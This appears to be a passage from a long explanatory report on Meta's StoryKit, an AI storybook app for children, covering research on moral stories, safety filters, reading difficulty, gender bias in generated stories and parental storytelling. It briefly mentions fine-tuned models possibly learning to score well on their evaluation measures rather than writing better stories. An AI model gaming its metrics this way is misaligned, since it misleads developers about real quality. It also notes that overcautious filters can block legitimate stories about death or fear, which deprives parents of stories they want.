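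Lee and colleagues suspected that the praise made the difference, so they wrote a version without it, in which George lies and his father finds out and takes away his ax. Another 60 children heard the new version, and it worked no better than "The Tortoise and the Hare." The experiment is good evidence that the ending matters, because the hero and the misdeed stayed the same.

The original story's effect was still modest. Lee and colleagues write that it made children more than three times less likely to lie, but that figure is a ratio of odds, which makes the change sound larger than it was. Lying fell by about 18 percentage points, and Sai and colleagues point out that half of the children who had peeked still lied.

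Besides reading to the children, the experimenter asked each one whether it is OK to tell lies. She then told those who had heard about Washington that she wanted them to be like him, and had them agree to tell the truth. Lee and colleagues acknowledged that they could not say whether the story alone would have worked.

In a study of 383 children aged three to six, Ding and colleagues (2024) found that stories in which honesty turns out well made children more truthful only if an adult encouraged them to try to be like the hero. This is awkward for Meta, which promotes StoryKit's lessons as not feeling like lectures. A child listening to the audiobook in the car won't get that encouragement unless a parent gives it.

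Other results are more favorable to the story itself. In the experiment by Sai and colleagues, 108 Chinese children heard one of three stories, 36 per story. The experimenter did not tell them to imitate anyone. After a story in which a boy confesses to picking his uncle's flowers and the uncle praises him, 13 children admitted that they had peeked. Five admitted it after the story about the boy whose father punished him for lying, and three after a story about a man practicing with his sword.

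Sai and colleagues then added a sentence to the story about the flowers, in which the experimenter said she would be happy if the child told the truth. The sentence made no difference, with 13 of 35 children confessing. Only 5 of 35 confessed when they heard the sentence without the story. The groups with and without the added sentence took part in separate rounds of the study, so comparing them is slightly less reliable than comparing the three stories.

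These two studies may not contradict each other. Encouragement could matter more for younger children, who need help to see the connection, and the stories and countries also differed. But the encouragement takes only one sentence, so a parent who wants a story to work has little reason to leave it out.

The replications also had mixed results. Sai and colleagues cite two Canadian studies in which stories about rewarded honesty made children more likely to tell the truth about someone else's misdeed. They also cite a Romanian study by Butean and colleagues (2021), in which stories about rewarded honesty or punished lying did not lead to more confessions among three- to six-year-olds. Sai and colleagues suggest that moral stories may need realistic human heroes, because some of the stories that didn't work featured an imaginary prince or an animal.

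Older children may benefit too. In *The Influence of Different Types of Moral Stories on Honest Behaviour*, Liang, Wang and Zhou (2025) tested 160 Chinese children aged 7 to 11. They told the children who heard the Washington story to be like him, and report that 79.2% of this group behaved honestly, compared with 42.6% of the control group. The story increased honesty at ages 7 to 10 but had no significant effect at 11.

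These percentages are hard to compare with the earlier ones because Liang and colleagues counted children who never peeked as honest. They also report a different figure for honesty in the control condition, 28.1%, when comparing that condition with "The Boy Who Cried Wolf". The result is in the same direction as in the experiments on younger children, but its size is uncertain.

Choosing a lesson in StoryKit leaves open how the story will teach it. A story about courage could show a rabbit whose friends admire him for entering a cave, or one who loses his friends because he ran away. The reports do not mention a way for parents to choose between such endings, though a parent may be able to ask for one in the description of the character or setting.

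### Sharing and animal heroes

StoryKit invites parents to photograph a toy, so many of its stories will presumably have animal heroes, such as rabbits and bears. Psychologists have tested whether children learn as much from animal characters as from human ones.

Nicole Larsen, Kang Lee and Patricia Ganea of the University of Toronto gave each child ten stickers and a chance to donate some to another child. They then read each child one of three books. The first was about sharing and had human characters. The second told the same story with animals that talked and wore clothes, and the third was about seeds. Afterward, each child received another ten stickers and could donate again. *Study*, a report from the children's media trade magazine Kidscreen, says 96 children aged four to six took part, 32 for each book.

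Children gave more after the story with human characters and less after the story with animals or the book about seeds, according to the researchers' summary in *Human Characters, Not Animals, Teach Children Best Moral Lessons* (Neuroscience News).

Pacific Standard's *Anthropomorphized Animals Fail to Teach Altruism* notes that generosity fell among both the children who heard the talking-animal story and those who heard about seeds. This suggests that children simply become reluctant to give a second time. The animal story probably failed to overcome this reluctance, rather than making children selfish.

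The likely reason for the failure is that some children didn't think the animals were like them. *Choosing Dora over Franklin*, a University of Toronto paper, reports that children who saw human characteristics in the animals shared more after hearing about them. Larsen recommends that parents ask children to explain parts of the story and help them see what it has in common with their own lives.

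*The animals in moral tales* describes a later experiment with four versions of a picture book, which was about either sharing or being busy and had either animal or human characters. Researchers read one version to each of 179 children aged three to seven and counted the stickers each child donated before and after. All four groups gave more after the story, including the two that heard about being busy. In the Toronto experiment, the children who heard an unrelated book gave less the second time. Donations can evidently rise or fall for reasons unrelated to a story's moral, so an increase after a sharing story proves little without a comparison group.

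Stories with animal characters also did worse in an experiment on honesty at the National University of Singapore (NUS). NUS's *Can classic moral stories with anthropomorphized animal characters promote children’s honesty?* (2025) explains that Ding and three colleagues told the George Washington story with a human, an elephant or a rat as George. In a fourth version, a human George did not confess. More than 200 children aged three to six took part, according to NUS's *Tails of truth* (2025).

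Three- and four-year-olds were significantly more honest after hearing the version in which a human George confesses than after the one in which he doesn't. The version with a rat, an animal the children disliked, was significantly less effective than the one with the human. The hero made no difference to five- and six-year-olds, but Sai and colleagues question whether the story failed at that age. Many of the older children confessed even after the version in which George doesn't confess, which left little room for the other versions to improve on it.

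A toy that a child loves, such as a stuffed rabbit, is a better candidate than a rat because it might seem more like a friend than an animal. None of these experiments used an animal that the child already loved. That would be worth testing, since putting a child's own toy in a story is one of the few things StoryKit can do that an ordinary picture book can't.

The rule about happy endings may not extend to sharing. A 2025 study of picture books, *The effectiveness of social-themed picture book reading in promoting children’s prosocial behavior*, cites an experiment by Yao and Enright in which children gave away more candy whether the hero was rewarded for sharing or suffered for refusing. It also cites work by Yu and colleagues in which the most effective story was about a character who felt guilty for not sharing. One possible explanation is that a story about a punished liar gives a child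 who has just peeked a reason to keep quiet, while a child deciding whether to share candy has nothing to hide. An app that used one kind of ending for every lesson would therefore be relying on evidence about only one lesson.

### Whether the effect lasts

Lee et al. and Sai et al. both tested children immediately after the story, and both say that lasting effects still need study.

The picture-book study is more informative because it lasted eight weeks. The researchers randomly divided 60 Chinese children aged four and five, with their parents, into two groups. One group of parents read their children 16 books about cooperation, sharing, helping and friendship, two a week. The other group read 16 books about science, creativity and daily habits. Before and after the eight weeks, an experimenter dropped some pens to see whether the child would help pick them up, and invited the child to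 give some of seven stickers to children at another kindergarten.

The combined score for helping and sharing rose from 2.00 to 2.70 in the group that read about social themes and from 2.47 to 2.60 in the other group. The difference between these gains was statistically significant. Most of the difference came from the stickers. Children in the social-themes group gave away about half a sticker more, on average, than they had before.

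This evidence is encouraging but fragile. The two groups finished at nearly the same level, so the first group's larger gain came mostly from its lower starting point. Low scores tend to rise toward the average on a retest, which could explain part of the improvement. The study also found a gain in empathy, but it measured this with questionnaires completed by parents who knew which books they had been reading. The researchers did not test later whether any of the gains lasted.

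There were 16 books, none of them personalized. If repetition on a theme produced the change, one story about kindness is a much weaker treatment. StoryKit could supply a new story on the same theme every night at no cost, which would suit this approach better than a single keepsake book.

### The rabbit called Leo

Leo's parents are asking for more than any of these experiments tested. The story's hero is a rabbit, which may weaken the story's effect, and the rabbit has Leo's name, perhaps to make up for that. Kruse and colleagues found no benefit from using a child's name, but they did not study whether it helps a child identify with a rabbit, which it might. Leo might also notice that the rabbit is in trouble for something he did that afternoon, and dislike the book.

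A more serious problem is that the children in the honesty experiments peeked before they heard the story, so it could make them more willing to admit peeking but couldn't prevent it. For Leo, the most direct application is that a story about a rabbit who confesses might make him more willing to say that he hit his sister.

Hitting is also harder to influence than sharing stickers. A child deciding how many stickers to give away is calm and has time to think, and an adult has just read him a book about sharing. Leo hits his sister when she knocks over his tower. He is angry, he heard the story last night, and he has about a second to remember the rabbit. Even if he could explain why rabbits should be gentle, he might not be able to use that knowledge when he needs it.

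The parents can still give the story a better chance of helping. They could ask for a human boy instead of a rabbit, and for a plot that shows what he does when his sister annoys him, such as calling his father or moving the tower to a table. The boy's parents could then praise him at the end. After reading, Leo's father could say he would like Leo to try the same thing tomorrow. Each of these changes has some support from the experiments on honesty or sharing, but none of those experiments tested ways to stop a child from hitting.

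The family would have difficulty telling whether the story had worked. Parents are most likely to make a story about hitting after a particularly bad week, and the next week will often be better whatever they read. They may also watch Leo more closely, or step in sooner when the tower falls. To isolate the story's effect, a researcher would have to recruit many families with the same problem, give half of them a story about hitting and the other half a story about something else, and count how often the children hit over the next several weeks.

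## Whether generated stories are suitable for young children

A story must be suitable for a young child before it matters whether it teaches the child anything. A suitable story contains nothing harmful, is easy enough for a child of that age to follow, and doesn't repeat stereotypes about boys and girls. These need separate tests because a story can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a story about a princess who waits politely in her tower would pass a violence filter but repeat a stereotype about girls, and a story in very simple words could still show its hero hiding in an oven, which would be dangerous for a child to copy.

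### Where a program can check for harm

A safety filter can check the parent's request, the finished text or the pictures, and an app can use all three checks.

Checking the request mainly guards against misuse, such as a teenager making a humiliating story about a classmate. In StoryKit, the check would apply to the photograph and to anything the parent types. But most parents ask for innocent things, such as a story about a rabbit, and checking the request can't catch unsuitable material that the language model adds.

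A common tool for checking the text a model writes is a *classifier*, a program trained on labeled examples to give each text a score. Shen, Gilda and colleagues (2026), in *Children's English Reading Story Generation via Supervised Fine-Tuning of Compact LLMs*, used a classifier called Detoxify on thousands of generated children's stories. A score near 0 means Detoxify found little offensive language. They read the stories with unusually high scores and found phrases such as "you're too fat" and "this smells too stinky", as well as a pig that gags and unfriendly rats.

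A story that insults a child's body is a real problem, but many four-year-olds would love the gagging pig. The developer has to choose the score at which the app blocks a story, and a strict cutoff will remove some harmless jokes along with the insults.

Such classifiers are also poor at detecting danger described in polite language. A story in which a child follows a friendly stranger into the woods, or eats pretty berries, may contain no offensive words. A developer could instruct a second language model to look for such dangers. *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for YOLI, a screenless board game for children aged three to six. One model writes a story and another edits it, and the perceived quality of the stories improved over successive rounds. An app could use such an editor to repair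 an unsuitable passage instead of rejecting the whole book.

Pictures need their own check because an image generator can add things that the text does not mention. Apple's *Design safe and age‑appropriate experiences for your apps and games* describes a developer tool that detects violent images and lets an app warn the user before showing them. Such a tool would probably miss the faults reported in Gemini Storybook's pictures. When Publishers Weekly (2025) tried it, some of the children had their heads on backward, and other users had reported characters with the wrong number of limbs. These mistakes could frighten a small child at bedtime.

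Words and pictures that are harmless separately can also be unsuitable together. For example, a page might pair the sentence "She took a big sip" with a picture of a kitchen that includes a bottle of cleaning fluid. Finding this problem requires checking the whole page.

### Meta's filters and the two age limits

Meta has not said which of these checks StoryKit makes. It mentions "safety guardrails", but these could be instructions to the language model or part of its training rather than checks.

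A PIN controls who can use an app or its features but doesn't change the stories. The App Store listing for *My Story Kids' Storybook Maker*, another story app, describes an optional parent PIN, a profile for each child, and switches for its community library, publishing and comments. StoryKit has no community, so its PIN might instead stop a child from making stories alone, which would be useful if the parent is supposed to see each story first.

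Meta restricts StoryKit to adults, yet the app is rated 4+ in the App Store, the lowest rating Apple gives. The two are probably compatible, because Meta's rule concerns who may operate the app, while the store rating describes how suitable its content is. A picture book for toddlers could likewise have both an adult buyer and a low age rating.

The explanation is weaker for an app that generates its content. No reviewer can read every story StoryKit might generate, as they could a finished picture book, so its 4+ rating depends partly on the filters working. Parents can set an iPhone to block apps above a chosen age rating, but this would not block a 4+ app. If Meta wants to keep children from operating StoryKit, it needs the PIN or some other check of the user's age.

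Some competing apps invite the child to take part. In the App Store description of *StoryMaker AI*, for example, parents are told to let their child pick an adventure and watch the AI write it. Meta's adults-only rule is more cautious because it puts an adult between the program and the child, but this only helps if the adult checks the story first. PCWPlus advises parents to do so, and Shen and colleagues recommend adult supervision, automatic filters and a clear warning that stories may still contain errors or unsuitable material. A parent can easily check a ten-page picture book beforehand, but will often hear an audiobook in the car at the same time as the child.

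### How many unsuitable stories a good filter would miss

Even a good filter will miss some unsuitable drafts if it checks enough stories. Suppose, using invented numbers, that families make 100,000 stories a night, 1 draft in 1,000 is unsuitable, and the filters catch 95% of those. About five unsuitable stories would still get through each night.

100,000 × 1/1,000 = 100 unsuitable drafts

100 × 0.05 = 5 unsuitable stories that reach families

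A family has a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting an unsuitable story on a given night, and a slightly under 2% chance of getting one if it makes a story every night for a year. Most parents would never see the filters fail, but Meta would be responsible for about 1,800 failures a year.

A second filter that also caught 95%, and whose mistakes were independent of the first one's, would reduce the five stories a night to one every four nights. In practice, the two would probably miss some of the same stories. For example, if neither flags the friendly stranger as a danger, adding the second filter doesn't help with that kind of story.

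Filters also block suitable stories. If they wrongly rejected 1% of the suitable drafts in this example, they would discard 999 a night, about ten times as many as the 95 bad drafts they caught. Parents might not notice, because the app could generate another draft. But overcautious filters would be more likely to reject stories about frightening or sad subjects, and could remove the ones that some parents most want. For example, a story about courage needs something to be afraid of, and a story for a child whose grandmother has died has to mention death.

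The figure of 1 in 1,000 is a guess, but there is a little evidence about the actual rate. Shen and colleagues found five or fewer stories with insulting or otherwise disturbing content in each set of 1,290, or at most about 4 in 1,000. At that rate, the filters in the example would miss 19 stories a night. The stories came from small models, and a newer, larger one might do better. But the researchers looked most closely at stories with high toxicity scores, so they could have overlooked problems in politer language.

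### Tests of other AI products for children

Since 2025, independent groups have tested several AI products for children, mostly chatbots and talking toys. The results have been poor, although most of these products do something harder than a storybook app does.

The U.S. Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer organization, tested AI toys for its 2025 safety report. In a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025), PIRG says that some companies had clearly added guardrails, but that some worked better than others and they sometimes failed entirely. One toy discussed adult sexual topics at length and introduced ideas the testers hadn't brought up.

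Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media for families, tested three talking toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, with accounts set to ages 6 to 13. *AI Toys* (2026), its assessment, rates their overall risk as unacceptable. All the toys had guardrails around sensitive topics, but Common Sense Media judged 27% of their outputs inappropriate for children. The problems included content about self-harm and drugs, risky advice, and unsafe role-play.

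The same organization rated Gemini Under 13, a children's version of Google's chatbot, as high risk. Common Sense Media's *Google’s Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) says it appeared to be the adult product with some extra safety features. The filters gave some protection, but testers easily found dangerous, inappropriate and potentially scary material.

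The 27% figure is a poor estimate of StoryKit's likely failure rate. A toy has to respond immediately to whatever a child says, and the testers presumably spent much of their time on difficult subjects. A storybook app starts from three choices made by an adult and has a minute or two to check the finished story. The tests are better evidence that a company's mention of filters is little guide to how well they work. They also show a weakness of adding filters to a model built for adults, which StoryKit may do if it uses one of Meta's general models.

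Test collections for child safety include MinorBench and Safe-Child-LLM, both cited in *Child Safety in Generative AI* (2026). Safe-Child-LLM covers a child's interactions with an AI system. A comparable test for storybooks would need to judge whole books, including their pictures. Researchers can also ask families. *StoryEcho* (2026), which describes a story system for picky eaters, includes a questionnaire in which caregivers report whether they reviewed a story before the child saw it and whether it had a clear problem, a minor problem or none.

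Expert review before launch can find other faults. One critic of Gemini Storybook told Publishers Weekly that she would not have released it until parents and early childhood experts had reviewed it and Google had been given a chance to use their feedback. The closest published example for generated stories is a small review in which two therapists assessed 21 stories from AdaptED Stories. Enkhjargal and colleagues report that the therapists generally found the text well organized, supportive in tone and easy to follow, but that some stories only partly matched their intended goal.

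### Reading difficulty

A harmless story can still be too hard for a young child, and how much this matters in StoryKit depends on the format. A child who is learning to read may try the printed PDF alone and get stuck on long words. The narrated picture book and the audiobook require no reading, but the child still has to understand the narration. A parent reading aloud can explain a difficult word such as "peculiar" or leave it out.

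A language model may not use simple language even when the product is for children. Common Sense Media tested Gemini Under 13 and found that the average answer was at a reading level between 10th and 11th grade, roughly ages 15 to 17. Only a quarter of the answers were below an eighth-grade level. Answers to questions are usually denser than stories, so a bedtime story from the same model might be much easier to read. But these answers were so far above a young child's level that developers should measure the reading level of the stories.

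A May 2026 study by Shen and colleagues examined whether small models, which are cheap to run, could learn to write stories for American children from kindergarten to second grade. They started with a reading curriculum of 129 lessons, each listing the speech sounds the child practices. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and Llama 3.3 70B, a larger and older Meta model, had each written ten stories for every lesson, for a total of 2,580 examples of 50 to 350 words.

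The researchers used these examples to *fine-tune* three models, which means giving an already trained model further training on a particular kind of text. Each had about 8 billion adjustable numbers, compared with 70 billion for the larger Llama. They tried four methods:

- ordinary fine-tuning on all the stories, as a baseline
- fine-tuning on only the 996 stories that were no worse than average on any of five automatic measures
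- fine-tuning on all the stories, but giving more weight to those that scored well on the five measures (the "rewarded" method)
- fine-tuning with simulated examples of children's reading mistakes added to the lesson's sounds

Each fine-tuned model then wrote ten new stories per lesson, or 1,290 in all. The researchers estimated their difficulty with the Spache formula, which dates from 1953:

grade = 0.141 × average sentence length + 0.086 × percentage of unfamiliar words + 0.839

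A story with eight words per sentence and 5% unfamiliar words scores 2.4 (1.13 + 0.43 + 0.84). One with 16 words per sentence and 15% unfamiliar words scores 4.4. Shen and colleagues treat a score below 3.0 as roughly second-grade level.

| Model | Method | Spache grade | Sentence complexity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Prompt only | 3.31 | 3.94 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Prompt only | 2.54 | 2.81 | 0.10 |
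| Llama 3 8B | Baseline | 4.05 | 4.63 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3 8B | Rewarded | 2.71 | 3.38 | 0.01 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | Baseline | 3.52 | 3.72 | 0.06 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | Rewarded | 2.56 | 3.12 | 0.02 |
| Apertus 8B | Baseline | 2.83 | 3.41 | 0.00 |
| Apertus 8B | Rewarded | 2.34 | 2.96 | 0.02 |

Lower is better in all three columns. The rewarded method made every small model's stories easier than its baseline stories, and easier than GPT-4o's. With this method, only Apertus had a lower Spache grade than Llama 3.3 70B, and none of the three small models wrote simpler sentences than Llama, so the paper's claim that the small models do better than both large ones on difficulty is only partly right. Apertus beat Llama on both measures after training with simulated reading mistakes, scoring 2.51 and 2.41.

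Shen and colleagues also based the training rewards on the same automatic measures they later used to test the models. They acknowledge that the models may have learned to score well on these measures instead of writing better stories. No teacher, parent or child evaluated the results, and the models were tested on the same lessons used in training. The large models got a single plain instruction with no examples. A current model with a careful prompt might reach the right level without special training.

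The Spache formula has a serious limitation, because shuffling the words within every sentence would not change a story's grade. One story that the researchers present as a bad example ends with "Fern towered whirlwind unbreakable." The formula counts the unfamiliar words in that sentence but cannot detect that it is nonsense. It also does not measure whether the plot makes sense or whether a listener can keep track of who is speaking.

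Easy text can also be repetitive. Sam, Pam, mats, pigs and farms kept turning up in the generated stories, partly because the models had learned from examples full of them. A child practicing the sound of "a" may not mind, but a bedtime story can use harder words when an adult is there to help, and may be better for them. A useful setting would therefore let users specify whether the child will read the story or listen to it, as well as the child's age.

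### Bedtime stories for daughters and sons

When a parent asks for a bedtime story for "my daughter" without saying what she likes, the program has to make up the details. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether language models make up different details for daughters and sons. It is the largest controlled comparison of this kind among the studies discussed here.

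The researchers gave every model the same request with three blanks, for the storyteller, the child's gender and the country from which the family descends. It asked for a complete bedtime story in English, of 100 to 200 words, with one main character and a clear moral. There were 12 storytellers, including mothers, grandfathers, teachers and family doctors, and 35 countries, one of them Mexico. The 16 models included versions of GPT, Claude, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. Each model wrote five stories for every combination:

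16 models × 35 countries × 12 storytellers × 2 genders × 5 = 67,200 stories

After removing refusals and failed attempts, the researchers had 62,873 stories. They compared stories that differed only in the child's gender, such as a Mexican grandmother's story for a grandson and the same model's story for a granddaughter. Almost all the stories (62,711) had a counterpart.

Muthukumarana and colleagues compared stories for daughters and sons by counting words from lists that psychologists had developed for studying stereotypes. The two main lists cover *agency*, words about acting and achieving, and *communion*, words about warmth and relationships. Agency words appeared 32.14 times per 1,000 words in stories for daughters and 34.88 times in stories for sons. Communion words appeared 49.33 times per 1,000 words in stories for daughters and 46.00 times in stories for sons.

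The study expresses each difference as a *log-rate ratio*, the natural logarithm of the rate for sons divided by the rate for daughters:

G = ln(rate for sons ÷ rate for daughters)

G is 0 if the rates are equal, positive if the words are more common in stories for sons, and negative if they are more common in stories for daughters. Because G is a logarithm, equal ratios in either direction give values of equal size. A word that is twice as common in stories for sons has a G of 0.69, and one that is half as common has a G of −0.69.

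For agency, 34.88 ÷ 32.14 is 1.085, and its logarithm is 0.082. Turning the logarithm back into a ratio gives an increase of 8.5%. For communion, the researchers' estimate is −0.069, a decrease of 6.7%. (The plain division gives −0.070. Their figure is slightly different because they also adjusted for the model, country and storyteller.)

Subtracting one value from the other shows how the balance between the two kinds of words changes:

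0.082 − (−0.069) = 0.151

The ratio of agency words to communion words is 16.3% higher in stories for sons than in stories for daughters. Stories for sons have about 76 agency words for every 100 communion words, compared with about 65 for daughters.

More specific lists show some larger differences:

| Words about | Per 1,000, daughters | Per 1,000, sons | Change for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sociability | 37.77 | 32.31 | −14.4% |
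| Assertiveness | 16.45 | 19.56 | +18.9% |
| Ability | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0% |
| Morality | 30.67 | 31.20 | +1.7% |
| Family | 4.99 | 4.81 | −3.7% |
| Career | 0.017 | 0.037 | +112.4% |

The striking career figure is based on only 320 words across the entire collection, so it is much less reliable than the differences in sociability and assertiveness, which are based on thousands of words.

Stories for sons leaned more toward agency than stories for daughters in all 15 models with enough usable stories, although the difference for Mistral 7B was too small to be sure of. The difference was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 0.402, which means the ratio of agency words to communion words was almost 50% higher for sons. GPT-4.1 used about as many agency words for sons as for daughters but fewer communion words for sons, while Gemma 3 12B used more agency words for sons and about the same number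 of communion words.

Averaged over the models, stories for sons had more agency words and fewer communion words than stories for daughters, for all 12 storytellers and all 35 countries. Sociability words were 18% less common in stories for sons than in stories for daughters when the storyteller was male, and 11% less common when the storyteller was female. If StoryKit passes the parent's and child's gender to a model that shows the same pattern, a father making a story for his son might get a slightly less sociable story than a mother would.

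Muthukumarana and colleagues also looked for the cause of the stereotype inside a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. They could tell almost perfectly from the model's internal numbers whether the request was for a son or a daughter. But replacing those numbers with ones from a request for the other gender did not reliably change the use of agency and communion words, so the experiment does not yet give developers a simple way to remove the stereotype. They tried this at three depths in the model and only at the end of the request, so the information may influence the story elsewhere.

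### What counting words can miss

A count of agency words is a rough measure of what happens in a story. "Mia lit the lantern and walked into the cave" shows a brave girl but may contain no words from the list. The count also covers every character, so if a strong, determined fisherman rescues the heroine, the adjectives describing him raise the story's agency score even though she does nothing.

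To see how much this mattered, three people compared 50 pairs of stories, each with one story for a daughter and one for a son. They rated which story showed more agency, communion, ability, interest in work and interest in family, on a scale from −2 to +2. They agreed fairly well, with scores between 0.76 and 0.80 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, for everything except interest in work, which they could judge in only 13 pairs.

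The word counts matched their judgments well for communion, with a correlation of 0.672. The correlations for agency (0.249), family (0.120) and ability (0.044) were weaker, and none was clearly different from zero. The correlation for the combined balance of agency and communion was 0.492. The finding that stories for daughters use warmer language is therefore fairly solid, but the finding about agency could reflect vocabulary more than plot. Muthukumarana and colleagues likewise describe their main results as differences in language, not direct measurements of what the characters do.

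All three raters were native Sinhala speakers aged 18 to 25 with backgrounds in engineering, and parents elsewhere might judge the stories differently. The researchers also had an OpenAI model rate the same pairs, and its ratings agreed only weakly with the human ones. That is a reason for caution about using one language model to check another's stories for stereotypes.

### Who gets to be the hero

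*Biased Tales*, a 2025 study by Rooein and colleagues, examined the main characters in generated children's stories. According to Muthukumarana and colleagues, it found gender and cultural differences in the main characters' attributes and in other parts of the stories. Its focus on main characters complements their own study, which counted words throughout the story.

In *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025) collected 148,082 short stories for children from five models, in a dataset called StereoBias-Stories. They counted names and words that indicate a male or female person, such as "Patrick" or "madame". When the request mentioned no character trait, about 72% of these names and words in GPT-4o's stories were male. Three of the other four models gave similar results. The smallest model's stories were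 nearly balanced, but they were also the worst in quality.

Asking for a trait usually made the stories more balanced, which is relevant because StoryKit always asks for a lesson. But traits that psychologists associate with stereotypes of women, such as empathy and caring, led to more female characters, and traits associated with stereotypes of men, such as assertiveness, generally led to more male ones. Empathy is one of StoryKit's lessons, so if its model behaves the same way, a child whose parents often choose empathy will see more female characters and may come to associate empathy with girls and women.

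The result for courage is harder to predict. When a request combined two positive traits, most models included more female characters than when it gave no traits, even if both traits were stereotypically male. Like other word counts, SBS can show that a girl is in the story but not whether she is the hero, the villain or a minor character.

Animal stories are a separate case, and they are important here because the app invites parents to photograph toys. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six models to continue a story about a talking animal whose gender the prompt did not specify. The animal was a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit, on its way to a farm, kitchen, river or store. The researchers checked which pronouns each of the 23,800 short stories used for the animal.

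The models called the animal "he" in 40.6% of the stories and "she" in only 2.2%. In the rest, they wrote "it" or repeated the animal's name. Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers have taught their models to avoid gender in order to reduce bias. If so, the method has worked badly here, because male animals still far outnumber female ones.

People also make the animal male more often than female, but they choose females more often than the models do. In an earlier survey, 1,327 people continued nearly the same story, and 13.4% of them made the animal female and 39.8% male. The paper says that the models were six times less likely than people to imagine a female animal. That slightly overstates the gap, because people wrote only about the river, and 2.8% of the animals in the models' river stories were female, about a fifth of the human figure. The survey's respondents were readers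 of a data journalism site and may not be typical.

Rabbits were female in 43 of 3,400 generated stories. If the app behaved like these models, a family that made one story a week about a toy rabbit, without giving its gender, could expect the rabbit to be "he" in about 28 stories a year and "she" in probably no more than one. If human writers like those in the survey wrote the stories, the family could expect a "she" in about eight.

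All of these figures are for English. A test in Mexico raises a different problem because Spanish nouns have grammatical gender. A model has to choose between *conejo* and *coneja* at the first mention of a rabbit, and it cannot avoid the choice by writing "it". The masculine form is the usual default, so the imbalance could well be greater in Spanish, but Finkley and colleagues leave such languages to future work.

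### Whether small differences matter to one child

One reasonable objection is that no child would notice a difference of 8.5%, which is less than half an agency word in a 150-word story. The difference in communion is half a word. If Leo heard the version for sons and his sister heard the version for daughters, the plot, the pictures and the parent's voice would vary far more than the vocabulary.

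Small differences in word counts add up over hundreds of stories. A daughter who heard a 150-word story every night for a year would hear about 150 fewer agency words than a son and about 180 more communion words. But she would also hear more than 1,700 agency words, so the pattern would become more regular while the proportion stayed the same as on the first night. Nobody has tested whether children pick up a pattern this faint. Even stories written to teach a lesson have had modest effects on behavior, and Muthukumarana and colleagues say that their results do not establish psychological harm.

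Finkley and colleagues cite research showing that female animals remained scarce in children's books throughout the 20th century. *Once Upon a Bias* does not compare its stories with ones written by people, so it cannot show whether generated stories are more biased than the library books they might replace.

The objection is much weaker against the results on heroes, because a child can notice without statistics that the rabbit is always a boy. Averages can also hide larger differences in particular stories. A gap of 8.5% could come from a tiny difference in every story, or from large differences in a few stories and none in the rest, such as a son slaying the dragon where a daughter comforts it.

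Fairness is also a concern, whether or not the stories cause measurable harm. Muthukumarana and colleagues start from the principle that if a parent has said nothing about a child's interests, changing "daughter" to "son" should not systematically narrow the roles offered. The program can still personalize stories under this principle. If a parent says a girl loves caring for animals, it can write her a story about a vet without guessing her interests from her gender.

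A developer could easily apply the principle by leaving the child's gender out of the prompt when the story doesn't need it, and by choosing an unnamed animal's gender at random. The random choice matters because a model given no gender still tends to use "he". Parents can do something similar by describing the toy as, for example, "a brave girl rabbit who finds her own way home", which sets both who the hero is and what she does. They would still have to check who fills the other roles.

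## Whether the app replaces the parent as storyteller

A parent who asks StoryKit for a story about a brave girl rabbit who finds her own way home has chosen the hero and the ending, and the app writes the rest. NDTV reports that some critics worry AI stories could replace personal moments between parents and children with a script on a phone screen. The Pakistani broadcaster Samaa TV reports a similar concern, that parents would have fewer chances to use their own creativity and strengthen the bond with their child.

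Neither outlet names the critics or gives their reasoning in full, but the argument seems to rest on three premises:

1. Parents and children benefit when the parent invents and tells a story.
2. StoryKit takes over the inventing, the telling or both.
3. Without the app, the parent would have invented and told a story.

A family loses something only if all three are true. If a father would otherwise have put on a cartoon, for example, the app hasn't replaced his storytelling.

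### Inventing, reading aloud and talking

Telling a child a story can involve inventing it, reading it aloud and talking about it. A father who makes up a bedtime story invents and talks at the same time, and he can change the plot when his daughter objects to it. With a library book, an author does the inventing, but the father still does the reading and talking, and few people would say that the author has replaced him.

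StoryKit's four formats leave the parent with different parts of the work.

| Format | Inventing | Reading aloud | Talking about the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture book | App, from the parent's choices | App | Parent, if present |
| Audiobook | App, from the parent's choices | App | Parent, if present |
| Read aloud | App, from the parent's choices | Parent | Parent |
| Printable PDF | App, from the parent's choices | Parent, or a child who can read | Parent, if present |

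The second premise is therefore mostly true of inventing the story, and true of reading it aloud in two formats. It isn't true of talking with the child about it, because none of the July reports describes a feature that asks the child questions or answers them. The app could still reduce how much parent and child talk. A parent reading aloud can stop mid-sentence to answer a question, but a parent playing a recording has to pause it or talk over it.

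### What shared reading does for children

In *shared reading*, an adult and a child read a book together and talk about it. *Dialogic reading* is a more deliberate form in which the adult gets the child to do much of the talking by asking open questions and discussing what words mean. A parent reading about Pip, the stuffed rabbit in the underwater kingdom, might ask why he is hiding behind the rock or whether the child has ever hidden from something. "Did you like that?" is less useful because the child can answer it in one word.

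Researchers usually test shared reading by comparing children in a reading program with a control group. A meta-analysis combines many such experiments by converting their results into *effect sizes*. Noble, Sala and colleagues, in *The impact of shared book reading on children's language skills*, based theirs on how much the children improved:

g = (gain with shared reading − gain in the control group) ÷ spread of scores at the start

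The spread is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the children's scores differ from one another. The full formula also has a small correction for experiments with few children. If the spread on a vocabulary test is 10 points, and children in the program gain 5 points while the control group gains 3, g is 0.2. If both groups started with the same average score, the average child in the program would score higher than about 58% of the control group.

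Noble and colleagues combined 54 experiments with 5,569 participants aged seven or younger and found an overall effect of 0.194. The effect was 0.263 when the control group carried on as usual, but close to zero (0.028) when the control group did another activity, such as structured play or writing together. Children may therefore benefit more from the extra attention than from the book.

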